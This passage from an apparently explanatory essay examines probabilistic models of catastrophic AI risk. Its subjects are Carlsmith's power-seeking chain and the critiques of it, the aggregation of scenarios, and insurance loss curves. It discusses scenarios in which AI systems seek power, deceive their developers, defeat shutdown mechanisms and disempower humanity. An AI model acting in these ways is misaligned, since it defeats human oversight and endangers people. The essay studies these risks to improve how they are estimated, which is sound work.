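| It is much harder to build ones that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
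| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

This is an event tree with a single path. It starts from a condition that may come about by 2070, rather than an event with a yearly frequency, so the result is a probability for the whole period.

Carlsmith asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". His central estimate varies between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he has in mind. The total is about 1% when he assigns low values to all the premises and about 40% when he assigns high ones. He also worries that most people he discusses the subject with are already concerned about it.

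In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, giving only the new total. Raising each of the first five probabilities by about 15% of its value, so that 40% becomes 46% and 65% becomes 75%, is enough to double the product from 5% to 10%.

### Updating on steps that haven't happened

By the chain rule, multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives exactly the right probability for the whole chain if each is conditional on all the earlier steps, however strongly the steps depend on each other. Carlsmith worded his premises that way. Critics accept the multiplication but doubt that anyone can estimate the fifth probability, which requires imagining a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage and judging the next step as a well-informed person in that world would.

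Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that people usually go wrong when they multiply probabilities along a chain, and he recommends never estimating in stages. *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates his argument with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures for the last two implied at most a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

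Silver may still have been right to give a low number in August, since Trump's success surprised many people. He more likely went wrong in his estimates for the later stages. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than Silver had assumed, so the chances for the remaining two should have been well above 50%. Silver certainly knew about conditional probabilities, but people tend to change their minds less when they only imagine a surprising result than when they see it happen.

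A forecaster who updates only partially on earlier failures can still greatly underestimate the risk, as a hypothetical case similar to the earlier one of skilled and unskilled attackers shows. Suppose an AI catastrophe requires four successive failures by governments or companies. These institutions are equally likely to be competent or incompetent, and each failure has a 20% chance if they are competent and an 80% chance if they are incompetent. The marginal probability of each failure is then 50%. But each failure is evidence of incompetence, so the conditional probabilities of the second, third and fourth are 68%, 76% and 79%, and the probability of all four is 21%. A forecaster who doesn't update at all gets 6%, and one who updates half as far as they should gets 12%.

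Yudkowsky's second complaint is that people avoid extreme probabilities. If the right probability for each of six steps is 95%, the product is 74%, but a forecaster who cautiously puts 85% on each step gets 38%. Anyone who wants a low result can get one by adding steps.

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, found signs of this in his own answers. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he first uses a three-premise version of the argument, which Carlsmith had included as a check. He assigns the premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which gives 77%. His quick answers to the six-premise version give about 69%, and he thinks even 77% is too low. One person's rough numbers aren't much evidence, but Soares got a lower figure from the longer version even though he was on guard against the problem.

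Carlsmith's own answers to the short version were 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 4.6%, close to his original 5%. He doesn't put much weight on the agreement, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

In his replies to Soares's comments, Carlsmith points out that some predictions do need many things to happen. Multiplying is right for a prediction that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Where a common factor drives several steps, he suggests making that factor a premise. In Trump's case, the premise might be "he is a very effective campaigner". Naming the hidden fault in the update example is the same remedy. For the four failures above, a forecaster who made the institutions' competence a premise would not have to imagine each failure in turn.

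For AI, it is less obvious which factor would link the steps. Carlsmith mentions the speed of AI progress and the general competence of civilisation, but he sees little real-world connection between, say, how hard it is to make AI systems safe and how soon they arrive. The steps may be linked mostly through the forecaster's evidence, as with the shared uncertainty in SaferAI's estimates. If the pessimists are right about the early steps, that is a reason to trust them on the later ones.

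Others who estimate in stages say they have already dealt with the problem. Jeff Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work this way. In a reply printed in *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, he says all his probabilities were conditional and that he left out alternative routes because one route was far more likely than the rest.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog gave a similar defence of a five-stage estimate that puts the probability of AI killing or disempowering humanity at 2.6%. He put a 90% chance on somebody building superintelligent agents, 30% on ordinary training failing to make them safe, 30% on better methods failing too, 40% on nobody shutting them down after a near miss, and 80% on the agents then being able to defeat humanity. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replies that calling the probabilities conditional doesn't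 make them conditional. He also objects that Bentham's Bulldog's appeal to general uncertainty about each stage makes little sense for a late stage, because the earlier stages already specify a very particular world.

That seems right, particularly about the third stage. If ordinary training has failed to make AI systems safe, the problem is probably harder than people expected, which makes the better methods more likely to fail too. Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance of each failure at 30%. If he raised the second to 60%, his total would double to 5.2%.

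### Necessary steps and sufficient causes

Yudkowsky's third complaint is that a chain leaves out other routes to the same outcome. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls a model *conjunctive* if the disaster needs several conditions together, and *disjunctive* if any one of several is enough. In a fault tree, these correspond to an AND gate and an OR gate directly under the top event. Carlsmith's chain is conjunctive. Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, treats ruin as disjunctive and puts its probability within our lifetimes above 90%. He thinks humanity has to solve the technical problem, ensure that the organisations building the systems are well run, and find a strategy that stops anyone else from destroying the world. Failure at any one of these could be enough for catastrophe.

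The choice between listing conditions for catastrophe and listing conditions for survival matters most for someone who has no idea how likely the individual steps are. If that person assigns 50% to each of six conditions that must all hold for catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe is 1.6%. It rises to 98.4% if they instead assign 50% to each of six conditions that must all hold for survival. Soares suspects that Carlsmith's 5% depends largely on this choice.

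Carlsmith had also rewritten his premises as six ways for things to turn out fine, which gave a 95% probability of avoiding catastrophe. Soares objects that this is still the same model, since any one of the six is enough for survival. He argues that a real check would list what survival *requires*. For illustration, he supposes that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%.

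Carlsmith replies that humanity might survive even if at least one of the three conditions is missing. For instance, a good research community might manage in fifteen years. If the chance of survival in that case is 20%, the overall chance rises from 22.5% to 38%.

Soares accepts that his conditions are correlated, because a civilisation that can solve one of these problems can probably solve others. The probability of survival is therefore higher than the product of the separate probabilities. He doesn't find this very comforting, because he thinks the common factor is humanity's general competence, which he rates low based on the response to COVID-19.

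Lists of sufficient causes can mislead too, because slightly overestimating many causes can make almost anything look likely, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. If ten independent causes each have a 5% chance of producing a catastrophe, the probability that at least one does is 40%. If a forecaster gives each cause 10%, which still sounds modest, the total rises to 65%. Mistakenly adding the ten 10% estimates would give 100%.

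Harms gives an example of how a long list can inflate the risk even when every item is conditional. The example divides the next hundred years into single years and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each, given survival in all the previous ones. The probability of extinction over the century is then 63%. But people who had lived safely alongside superintelligent AI until 2092 would have excellent evidence that 2093 would be safe too. A forecaster who still writes 99% for 2093 has failed to update on that evidence. Silver apparently made the same mistake, but here it makes the catastrophe look too likely.

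A single model can also be partly conjunctive and partly disjunctive. Carlsmith's fifth premise doesn't specify how the AI systems take power, so it covers many routes, such as persuasion, money, new technology or weapons. An analyst could put a fault tree with an OR gate behind that branch, as with the manual fallback in the update example. A longer chain therefore doesn't necessarily exclude more scenarios.

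A chain misses any route to catastrophe that skips one of its steps. Carlsmith acknowledges that somebody might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or accidentally deploy systems that looked unattractive to deploy. He therefore calls his product a lower bound, but he doesn't think such routes account for anything near half of the risk. If he is right, the total would be below about 10%, twice the product. Soares thinks the omission is more serious.

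### Carlsmith's chain as an interactive model

A project called Modelling Transformative AI Risk turned Carlsmith's chain into an interactive model that multiplies six probabilities, which the user sets with sliders. The model also includes estimates from researchers whom Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, had asked to review his report. Their overall probabilities ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%.

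The model represents this disagreement by fitting a distribution to the reviewers' answers on each premise. It then draws a value for each of the six premises, multiplies the values, and repeats the process. One output is an exceedance curve of expert opinion, which implies that about 10% of experts would put the probability of catastrophe above 17%, and about 5% above 27%.

The model draws the six values independently, as its builders acknowledge, but the reviewers' answers don't look independent. Nine reviewers gave a number for every premise, and two of them gave numbers whose products are above 27%, at 30% and 44%. The table shows four ways to combine the nine sets of answers.

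| Method | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Average each premise, then multiply | 5.6% |
| Multiply each reviewer's answers, then average | 11.2% |
| Take the median for each premise, then multiply | 9.6% |
| Multiply each reviewer's answers, then take the median | 3.5% |

The second figure is twice the first because reviewers who were pessimistic about one premise tended to be pessimistic about others. Drawing an estimate for each premise independently removes this correlation, which makes high overall estimates less common. SaferAI's method of drawing from one expert at a time would preserve it.

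The last two rows show a separate problem with medians. The median answer comes from a different reviewer from one premise to the next, so the product of the six medians may not be close to any one reviewer's product. The model displays 9.15% as the reviewers' median, apparently calculated this way, although only four of the nine reviewers had products of about 9% or more.

Using the median can also make greater uncertainty look like lower risk. When more and more uncertainty is added to each of Carlsmith's six probabilities, the model's median total probability falls from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly changes. Suppose there are only two steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 20% or 80%. The possible products are 4%, 16%, 16% and 64%. Their median is 16%, but their mean is 25%, the same as if both probabilities were known to be 50%. If the steps were conditions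 for survival instead, the same uncertainty would lower the median chance of survival. The model's builders call the apparent change in risk an illusion, because a decision about precautions should use the mean.

Research fellows who tried the model at a workshop had more trouble with the steps than with the arithmetic. Several of their scenarios didn't fit the step that requires a trillion dollars of damage. An AI system that gained power legally, or through quiet manipulation and economic pressure, might do no obvious damage until it was in control. The chain can't represent a route that skips this step, so the user must either leave the route out or stretch the meaning of "damage". The fellows also weren't sure whether to count money that governments spent on defence.

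The third premise caused a different difficulty because it can be true even when some careful developers have safe APS systems, which might help defend against the dangerous ones. To answer the fourth question, users therefore had to average over worlds with strong defenders, worlds with early warnings and worlds where one system suddenly gets ahead of the others. Several fellows wanted to split the third premise into two, one about whether anybody builds dangerous systems and one about how hard it is to build safe ones. This would make the fourth question easier to answer but would also lengthen the chain.

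### Comparing the chain with a direct estimate

One way to check a multiplied estimate is to ask the same people for the probability of the outcome itself. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) allows a rough comparison. The forecasting company Good Judgment had superforecasters review his report, first alone and then as a team who could question each other, with a last round of updates in May 2023. Their median probabilities for the six premises were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to about 0.2%. Their median for the whole chain was 1%, about five times as high.

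The gap is in the direction Yudkowsky would predict, but multiplying medians could have produced it even if no one failed to update. Among Carlsmith's reviewers, the product of the medians was nearly three times the median of their individual products, so multiplying medians can err in either direction. A fair test has to compare each person's product with that person's own direct estimate.

One reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave probabilities for the six premises that multiply to 44%, but he put the overall probability at 65%. His overall figure may include routes outside those premises, so the gap isn't clear evidence against multiplying. Most of the other reviewers' overall figures match the products of their answers, probably because they just multiplied.

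The superforecasters' answers to the separate premises show more about where people disagree than a single direct estimate would. Their first three probabilities multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%, so they considered it more likely than he did that the world would reach the point where dangerous systems are tempting to deploy. Their last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. Part of that fiftyfold difference is about values, since the sixth premise concerns how bad it would be for humans to lose power.

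In a cleaner experiment on simpler events, published by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel in 1973, people chose between bets on drawing coloured marbles from a bag. Most preferred a bet on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, which has a 48% probability, to a bet with a 50% probability. They also preferred the 50% bet to a bet on drawing red at least once in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, which has a 52% probability. People thus seem to overestimate the probability of chains and underestimate that of lists of alternatives when they judge them as a whole, so a direct estimate isn't a neutral check on a product of probabilities. But the draws were independent and the bettors knew the odds, so the experiment doesn't test whether people update enough.

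In a 1994 study, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked Stanford students to estimate the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to various causes. Students who judged natural causes as a whole gave an average of 58%, but when others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, splitting the category raised the total from 32% to 53%. Natural causes accounted for more than 90% of deaths, so splitting made the estimate for natural causes more accurate and the estimate for unnatural causes much less accurate. Since splitting raised the total whether or not this improved accuracy, there is good reason to distrust a long list of ways AI could cause a catastrophe unless the forecaster has also estimated the overall probability of one.

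When the two estimates disagree, the forecaster can use the chain to look for the reason. Suppose someone accepts Carlsmith's six probabilities but, asked directly, puts the risk at 15%. No single step can explain the difference, because even making one of the 40% premises certain would raise the product only to 13%. Either the forecaster believes that several steps are likelier than they said, perhaps because they updated too little along the way, or they are thinking of a route to catastrophe that isn't in the chain.

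## From branches to a total

Adding the probabilities of two routes to catastrophe gives the right total only if the two routes can't both happen.

### When results can be added

Every faulty update follows exactly one path through an event tree, so the frequencies of the paths can be added. In the illustrative update example, a fault reaches every distributor and the operators cope 0.112 times a year, while a fault reaches every distributor and the fallback fails 0.048 times a year, for a total of 0.16 times a year.

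Separate trees can overlap, so adding their totals can count the same blackout twice. Suppose the analyst draws a second tree that starts from a severe winter storm, and finds that storms lead to catastrophic blackouts 0.03 times a year. In a third of these blackouts, or 0.01 a year, the agent mishandled the storm because a faulty update had corrupted its forecasts. The update tree already includes those blackouts in its 0.048 a year, since a storm is one of the conditions in which the fallback can fail. The right total is therefore 0.048 + 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.068 a year, rather than the 0.078 from simply adding the two trees. The analyst can avoid the overlap by limiting the storm tree to storms that arrive while no faulty update is running.

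With three scenarios, the correction is

P(A or B or C) = P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − P(A and B) − P(A and C) − P(B and C) + P(A and B and C)

This is the *inclusion–exclusion* formula. The last term restores the cases that the three subtractions removed once too often. If each scenario has a probability of 10%, each pair occurs together with a probability of 4%, and all three occur together with a probability of 3%, the total is 30 − 12 + 3 = 21%. For ten scenarios the formula has 1,023 terms, which is too many to estimate in practice. The sum of the individual probabilities is always an upper bound, and subtracting only the pairs gives a lower bound. In the three-scenario example, these bounds are 30% and 18%. An analyst who knows nothing about the overlap can say only that the total lies between the largest single probability and the sum.

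Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent loss of human influence, and note that these may coincide. They give no probabilities, but if an analyst assigned the three outcomes 1%, 2% and 3%, the chance of at least one would be between 3% and 6%.

Expected losses are easier to combine. The expected total is the sum of the scenarios' expected losses, however strongly the scenarios depend on each other, as long as the analyst avoids counting the same damage twice, which can be hard. In one of SaferAI's nine scenarios, criminals steal passwords to sell, and in another, criminals buy stolen passwords to extort a firm. If the losses in the first scenario include the damage the buyers do, the sum counts the extortion twice. Insurers have a similar difficulty, since a single disputed transfer of money could lead to claims under crime, cyber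 and social-engineering policies, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*.

### The same expected loss with a different tail

In an illustrative case, 1,000 deployments of an AI system each have a 0.001 chance per year of a failure that costs $10 million. If they fail independently, the expected number of failures is 1 a year and the expected loss is $10 million a year.

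Half of that chance could instead come from a shared update that has a 0.0005 chance per year of making all 1,000 deployments fail together. Each deployment would still fail with a probability of about 0.001, so the expected loss would still be about $10 million, but the probabilities of particular losses would be very different.

| Loss in a year is at least | Independent failures | Half the chance in a shared update |
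|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 63% | 39% |
| $20 million | 26% | 9% |
| $50 million | 0.4% | 0.07% |
| $100 million | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| $1 billion | practically zero | 1 in 2,000 |
| $10 billion | practically zero | 1 in 2,000 |

Each entry is an *exceedance probability*, the chance that the year's loss is at least the stated amount. Plotting these for every amount gives an *exceedance curve*. Kaplan and Garrick preferred this curve to a single product of probability and consequence. The area under the curve equals the expected loss, so if the expected loss stays the same, dependence can raise the curve in one place only by lowering it in another. Here the two curves cross between $60 million and $70 million.

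Banks often reduce the curve to one number, and their choice of number can determine whether risk appears to rise or fall. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes two such numbers. *Value at risk* at the 99% level is the amount that losses do not exceed in 99% of years. *Expected shortfall* is the average loss in the worst 1% of years. In the example, the shared update lowers the value at risk from $40 million to $30 million but raises the expected shortfall from $44 million to about $530 million.

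Insurers worry mostly about rare, very large losses. AI Central's *The coverage gap* cites Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who thinks the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but can't price a failure in a widely used model that brings thousands of claims at once. If deployments failed independently, an insurer that covered all 1,000 and held $500 million in reserve would practically never run out of money. With the shared update, it would have a 1-in-2,000 chance each year of facing claims twenty times its reserve.

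It probably wouldn't learn this from its own records. A decade of claims has a 99.5% chance of containing no shared failure, and the average loss in a decade without one is about $5 million a year, half the correct figure.

### Borrowing a distribution of losses

Perrier aims to estimate the whole distribution of losses when AI takes over one step of a longer process. The main example is a delivery business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and carrying them to the customer. Each stage gets its own distribution. Copulas or a *Markov chain* can then link the stages. A Markov chain is a set of states, such as "normal" and "major failure", with probabilities of moving between them. A simulation draws a result for every stage and adds the results up. Repeating this many times produces an exceedance curve.

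This approach lets the analyst run the process with and without AI. Replacing people or ordinary machines with AI may make small failures rarer but introduce a small chance of a very large one, which a comparison of averages could easily hide.

Because data on AI losses are scarce, Perrier suggests starting with a "lookalike" distribution from a comparable system. For an AI-controlled warehouse robot, this might be the record of ordinary robots. With a small probability ε, the model replaces the ordinary result with a draw from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are far more common than in a bell curve. Perrier's suggestion is the generalised Pareto distribution, for which

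P(loss above *z*) = (1 + ξ*z*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ the heaviness of the tail. The analyst initially chooses ε and ξ by judgement and revises them as real data arrive.

The revisions may come too late to correct the estimated probability of the most costly failures. As an illustration, suppose σ is $1 million and two analysts choose 0.5 and 0.9 for ξ. The median extreme failure costs $0.83 million in the first model and $0.96 million in the second, so a record of ten or twenty such failures would hardly distinguish them. But the probability that an extreme failure costs more than $1 billion is about 1 in 250,000 in the first model and 1 in 1,900 in the second. The usual tests of fit don't help much, because nearly all the data they use come from ordinary days.

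### A single number for loss of control

One preprint, posted in June 2026 without peer review, estimates a total probability of 12.8% that humans lose control over advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. The estimate comes from a bow-tie model with six threats on the left, each with two or three safeguards against it. The model multiplies the failure probabilities along each row, then adds up the rows. The table uses the central value of each input.

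| Threat | Starting probability | All safeguards fail | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI rapidly improves itself | 15% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| An AI seeks power and resources | 18% | 11.0% | 2.0% |
| A misaligned AI deceives its developers | 20% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| Bad values become impossible to correct | 12% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| An AI defeats the shutdown mechanisms | 14% | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| People misuse an AI as a weapon | 10% | 24.8% | 2.5% |
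| **Sum** | **89%** | | **12.4%** |

(The simulation gives slightly more than 12.4% because some of the input ranges lean upward.)

Adding the rows is right only if no two threats can occur together. The preprint assumes this, but it is hard to believe, because an AI that seeks power has good reason to deceive its developers and resist shutdown, so several rows may describe parts of the same event. The starting probabilities are also suspicious. They add up to 89%, and to 128% at the upper ends of the preprint's ranges, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive events cannot add up to more than 100%. If the threats overlapped as much as possible, the total would be only 2.7%, the largest row.

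The model multiplies the safeguards' failure probabilities as if they were independent, which makes the total too low if the safeguards tend to fail together. The row on deception lists three safeguards: training the AI to accept correction, monitoring its internal workings, and a group of alignment techniques. An AI that can fool its monitors has probably fooled its trainers as well. If the safeguards in each row failed together as often as their separate probabilities allow, the total would be about 38%.

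With the same central inputs, the total could be between 2.7% and 38%, depending on which failures overlap. Even this range assumes that the safeguards don't compensate for each other's weaknesses. The published interval is much narrower because the simulation draws all 23 inputs on the left side independently, so high and low draws mostly cancel out. If every input were at the same percentile in each draw, the 90% interval would run from about 6% to 23%. The preprint presents the narrow interval as evidence of robustness, but acknowledges that correlated failures could make the risk higher.

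On the right side of the bow-tie, the model also adds the severities of six consequences, including infrastructure collapse, economic breakdown and extinction, even though they overlap. The total can therefore exceed the severity scale, which runs from 1 to 10. The preprint reports an expected severity of 1.85, given that humans have lost control, and infers that the safeguards on that side work well. But its stated formula multiplies every consequence by the probability of losing control, so the result is not conditional on that loss. With the central inputs, the formula gives about 1.8 with this factor and about 14 without it.

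### Why SaferAI gives no total

Murray and colleagues also wanted a total, which decision-makers could compare with a limit on tolerable risk. They found that each scenario needs a lot of detail for a credible estimate, so they could model only a few. Their initial lists of attackers, targets and methods allow 560 combinations, and SaferAI modelled nine scenarios.

One suggestion is to treat the modelled scenarios as a sample of a wider category of risk, estimate how the two relate, and use that to convert a limit for the category into a limit for the scenarios. For example, if society tolerates $10 billion a year of expected damage from AI-assisted cybercrime, and SaferAI's nine scenarios account for a fifth of the total, their combined damage has to stay below $2 billion. This is a reasonable way to set a limit, but the scenarios' share of the damage is nearly as hard to estimate as the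 total. That share may also shrink as criminals find new uses for AI, because SaferAI chose the scenarios partly for being common already.

Adding the nine models wouldn't produce an exceedance curve for cybercrime either. Murray and colleagues explain that the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about an average, not the full spread of possible losses. They expect this to make the total too low when losses have a heavy tail, and advise modelling the tail separately.

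### A hundred million and a hundred billion

Insurers have two very different numbers for losses from AI, and the smaller comes from claims. Allianz Commercial thinks the AI-related cases it is tracking could easily cost the insurance industry around $100 million, according to a report summarised in IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026). These cases include accidents that claimants blame on faulty AI safety systems in vehicles, and shareholder lawsuits over misleading statements about AI. Claims so far wouldn't put AI among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers.

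Allianz warns that confirmed claims understate the exposure, because AI's part in a loss is often hard to identify and insurers may record the loss under cyber, product liability or crime. The total also depends on what counts as an AI loss. Allianz includes losses that AI causes, contributes to or helps a criminal inflict, as well as losses that have another cause but last longer or cost more because of reliance on AI. In the power-network example, a blackout started by a fallen tree would count if it lasted longer because the operators had forgotten how to work without the agent.

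A July 2026 report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimates that a single AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), the report estimates that the wider economic damage could reach trillions of dollars if insurers withdrew cover, businesses lost interest in AI and investors moved their money elsewhere. It also estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is in conventional policies that don't mention AI.

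PYMNTS gives no method or probability for the $100 billion, and Insurance Business calls it a risk scenario. The figure therefore marks an amount on the horizontal axis of an exceedance curve but not the curve's height there. A catastrophe of that size would add $1 billion to the expected annual loss if its probability were 1 in 100 per year, but only $10 million if it were 1 in 10,000. Figures in the trillions call for even more care because they depend on how insurers, customers and investors react, and insurers are withdrawing cover partly because they fear correlated losses.

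Everyone behind the report has a stake in the subject. AIUC is backed by the Lloyd's of London insurance marketplace, and its co-founder Rune Kvist used to work at Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Some people in the insurance industry told the Financial Times that warnings like AIUC's are overblown and part of a campaign to sell new AI policies. The AI companies benefit if insurance becomes available, because it reassures regulators and investors. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports. These interests are a good reason to want the calculation before using the figure, though they don't make the figure wrong.

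The two figures are consistent, even though one is a thousand times the other. In the example of the 1,000 deployments, the insurer would expect a record of modest claims in nearly every decade, with or without the shared update.

Several groups are working on the steps between individual branches and a total. RAND's *How Insurers Are Responding to AI Risks* (2026) identifies five ways AI losses could accumulate across different kinds of insurance. The analytics company CyberCube has sorted AI events into six families and lists single points of failure among the features AI risk shares with cyber risk. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes shared institutions for the industry, including incident data collection and catastrophe models, and argues that they could make AI policies with limits in the billions possible by 2030. For comparison, the Hindustan Times reports that the reinsurer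 Munich Re currently covers errors by AI models up to $50 million.

### Whether anyone can check a total

Participants in the 2026 workshop on AI risk modelling thought that many current estimates may in effect be lower bounds, because they leave out most possible scenarios. Jackson and colleagues add that a lower bound can still help compare precautions, but isn't much use for showing that a system is safe. A leak term can stand for the missing scenarios, though someone has to guess its size.

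A total with scenarios missing is a lower bound only if the rest of the calculation doesn't overstate the risk. The bow-tie preprint leaves out some routes to catastrophe, which lowers its total, and sums the probabilities of overlapping threats, which raises it. Its 12.8% is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound.

The usual way to check a risk model is to compare it with what happened. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the catastrophes in AI risk models haven't occurred. Their absence is weak evidence, because five years without a catastrophe rule out, with 95% confidence, only frequencies above about 0.6 per year. Ruling out the frequency in the update example, 0.048 per year, would take about 62 years without a catastrophe, and the system would have to stay the same throughout.

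Having many deployments shortens the wait for evidence about failures that affect them separately. A year with 1,000 deployments provides 1,000 deployment-years of evidence about these failures, but only one year of evidence about failures from a shared update that affects every deployment.

Agreement with expert estimates is a poor check on the total. The bow-tie preprint reports a result close to expert estimates, but it derived many of its inputs from the same experts, including Carlsmith. For several safeguards, according to its notes, no source states the failure probability and the value is inferred. Murray and colleagues recognise that two methods can agree and both be wrong.

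Near misses are better evidence about dependence than years without a catastrophe. A near miss in the update example occurs when a fault reaches every distributor but the operators successfully take over. The tree that assumes independence predicts an average of 0.38 near misses in ten years, and the tree with dependence predicts 1.12. Two near misses in a decade would therefore be about four times as likely under dependence, whereas ten years without a catastrophe would be only about 1.6 times as likely under independence. But two near misses are too few to show how often the fallback fails.

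According to Jackson and colleagues, nobody documents AI near misses well enough for this yet. IT-Online reports that the MIT AI Risk Initiative recorded 179 AI incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025. The increase could reflect more failures per system, more systems or more reporting, so an analyst can't convert it into a frequency. Companies also have little reason to publicise mistakes that did no harm. Workshop participants suggested copying NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which gave airlines a neutral place to report incidents they were reluctant to share directly with regulators.

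An analyst can also test individual factors instead of the total. One of SaferAI's models predicts a large rise in double-extortion attacks per criminal group once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench. In these attacks, the criminals lock a company's data and also threaten to publish it. Murray and colleagues think firms that track cybercrime would notice such a rise. They also want to publish predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps people attack computer systems. But AI keeps improving while the attacks are being counted, so it will be hard to attribute a change in the count to one level of AI ability. Even if every factor passed its test, the total could still be wrong because the model could misstate how the factors are correlated.

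### Testing the assumptions and the ranking

*Sensitivity analysis* measures how much a result changes when the analyst changes an input. An input's exact value matters less if even a large change in it barely affects the total, but a single estimate of the total is unreliable when a small change in an input would alter it greatly. As Jackson and colleagues point out, a stable result may still be inaccurate.

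The result also depends on which assumptions the analyst decides to vary. In the bow-tie preprint, the starting probabilities of the six threats had the largest effect of the inputs tested, moving the total between 8.2% and 17.9%. The analysis did not vary the assumptions that the threats are mutually exclusive and that the safeguards fail independently. Changing those two assumptions can move the total between 2.7% and 38%.

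Jackson and colleagues suggest that an analyst may still be able to rank the safeguards correctly when the absolute figures are this uncertain. However, assuming independence put the wrong repair first in the example of the two filters that shared a flaw, though that example was invented to make the point.

For a less artificial test, the table uses the preprint's numbers to show how much the total falls when one group of safeguards moves to the strong end of its range. The safeguards in each row are independent in the middle column and fail together as often as possible in the last. The preprint's own comparison omits limits on computing power and model size, though they protect against three of the six threats.

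| Safeguards made stronger | Fall in the total, independent | Fall in the total, maximum dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on computing power and model size | 11.6% | 12.5% |
| Alignment techniques | 10.4% | 10.5% |
| International governance | 6.5% | 0% |
| Shutdown mechanisms | 5.2% | 0% |
| Access controls and licensing | 4.4% | 2.7% |

With maximum dependence, the first two keep their ranks, access controls rise from last to third, and the benefits of improving governance and shutdown mechanisms disappear. Only the most reliable safeguard in a series then affects the result, so a modest improvement to a weaker one changes nothing. A government with money for two of these would choose the same two with or without this dependence, but one considering only shutdown mechanisms would first need to know about it.

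Rankings of safeguards therefore seem more reliable than totals, but mainly where the differences between safeguards are large or the best ones defend against several threats. Most current models assume that safeguards fail independently, so several could give the same wrong ranking for that reason alone. A shared ranking is better evidence when at least one of the models allows safeguards to fail together.

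Jackson and colleagues mention a method from weather forecasting that averages several models and gives more weight to those that have predicted better. Models of AI catastrophes have no track record comparable to that of weather models, whose forecasts can be checked the next day, so the weights would have to come from judgement.

The order can also depend on which part of the exceedance curve the analyst wants to lower. For the 1,000 deployments, suppose one measure halves the separate failures and another halves the chance of a bad shared update. Each cuts the expected loss by about $2.5 million a year. Halving the separate failures reduces the chance of any failure from 39% to 22% but leaves the chance of losing at least $1 billion at 1 in 2,000. Halving the chance of a bad update cuts the chance of that loss to 1 in 4,000 but hardly affects the chance of any failure. A company that wants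 fewer bad years would therefore choose the measure against separate failures, while a regulator concerned with catastrophes would choose the one against bad updates.
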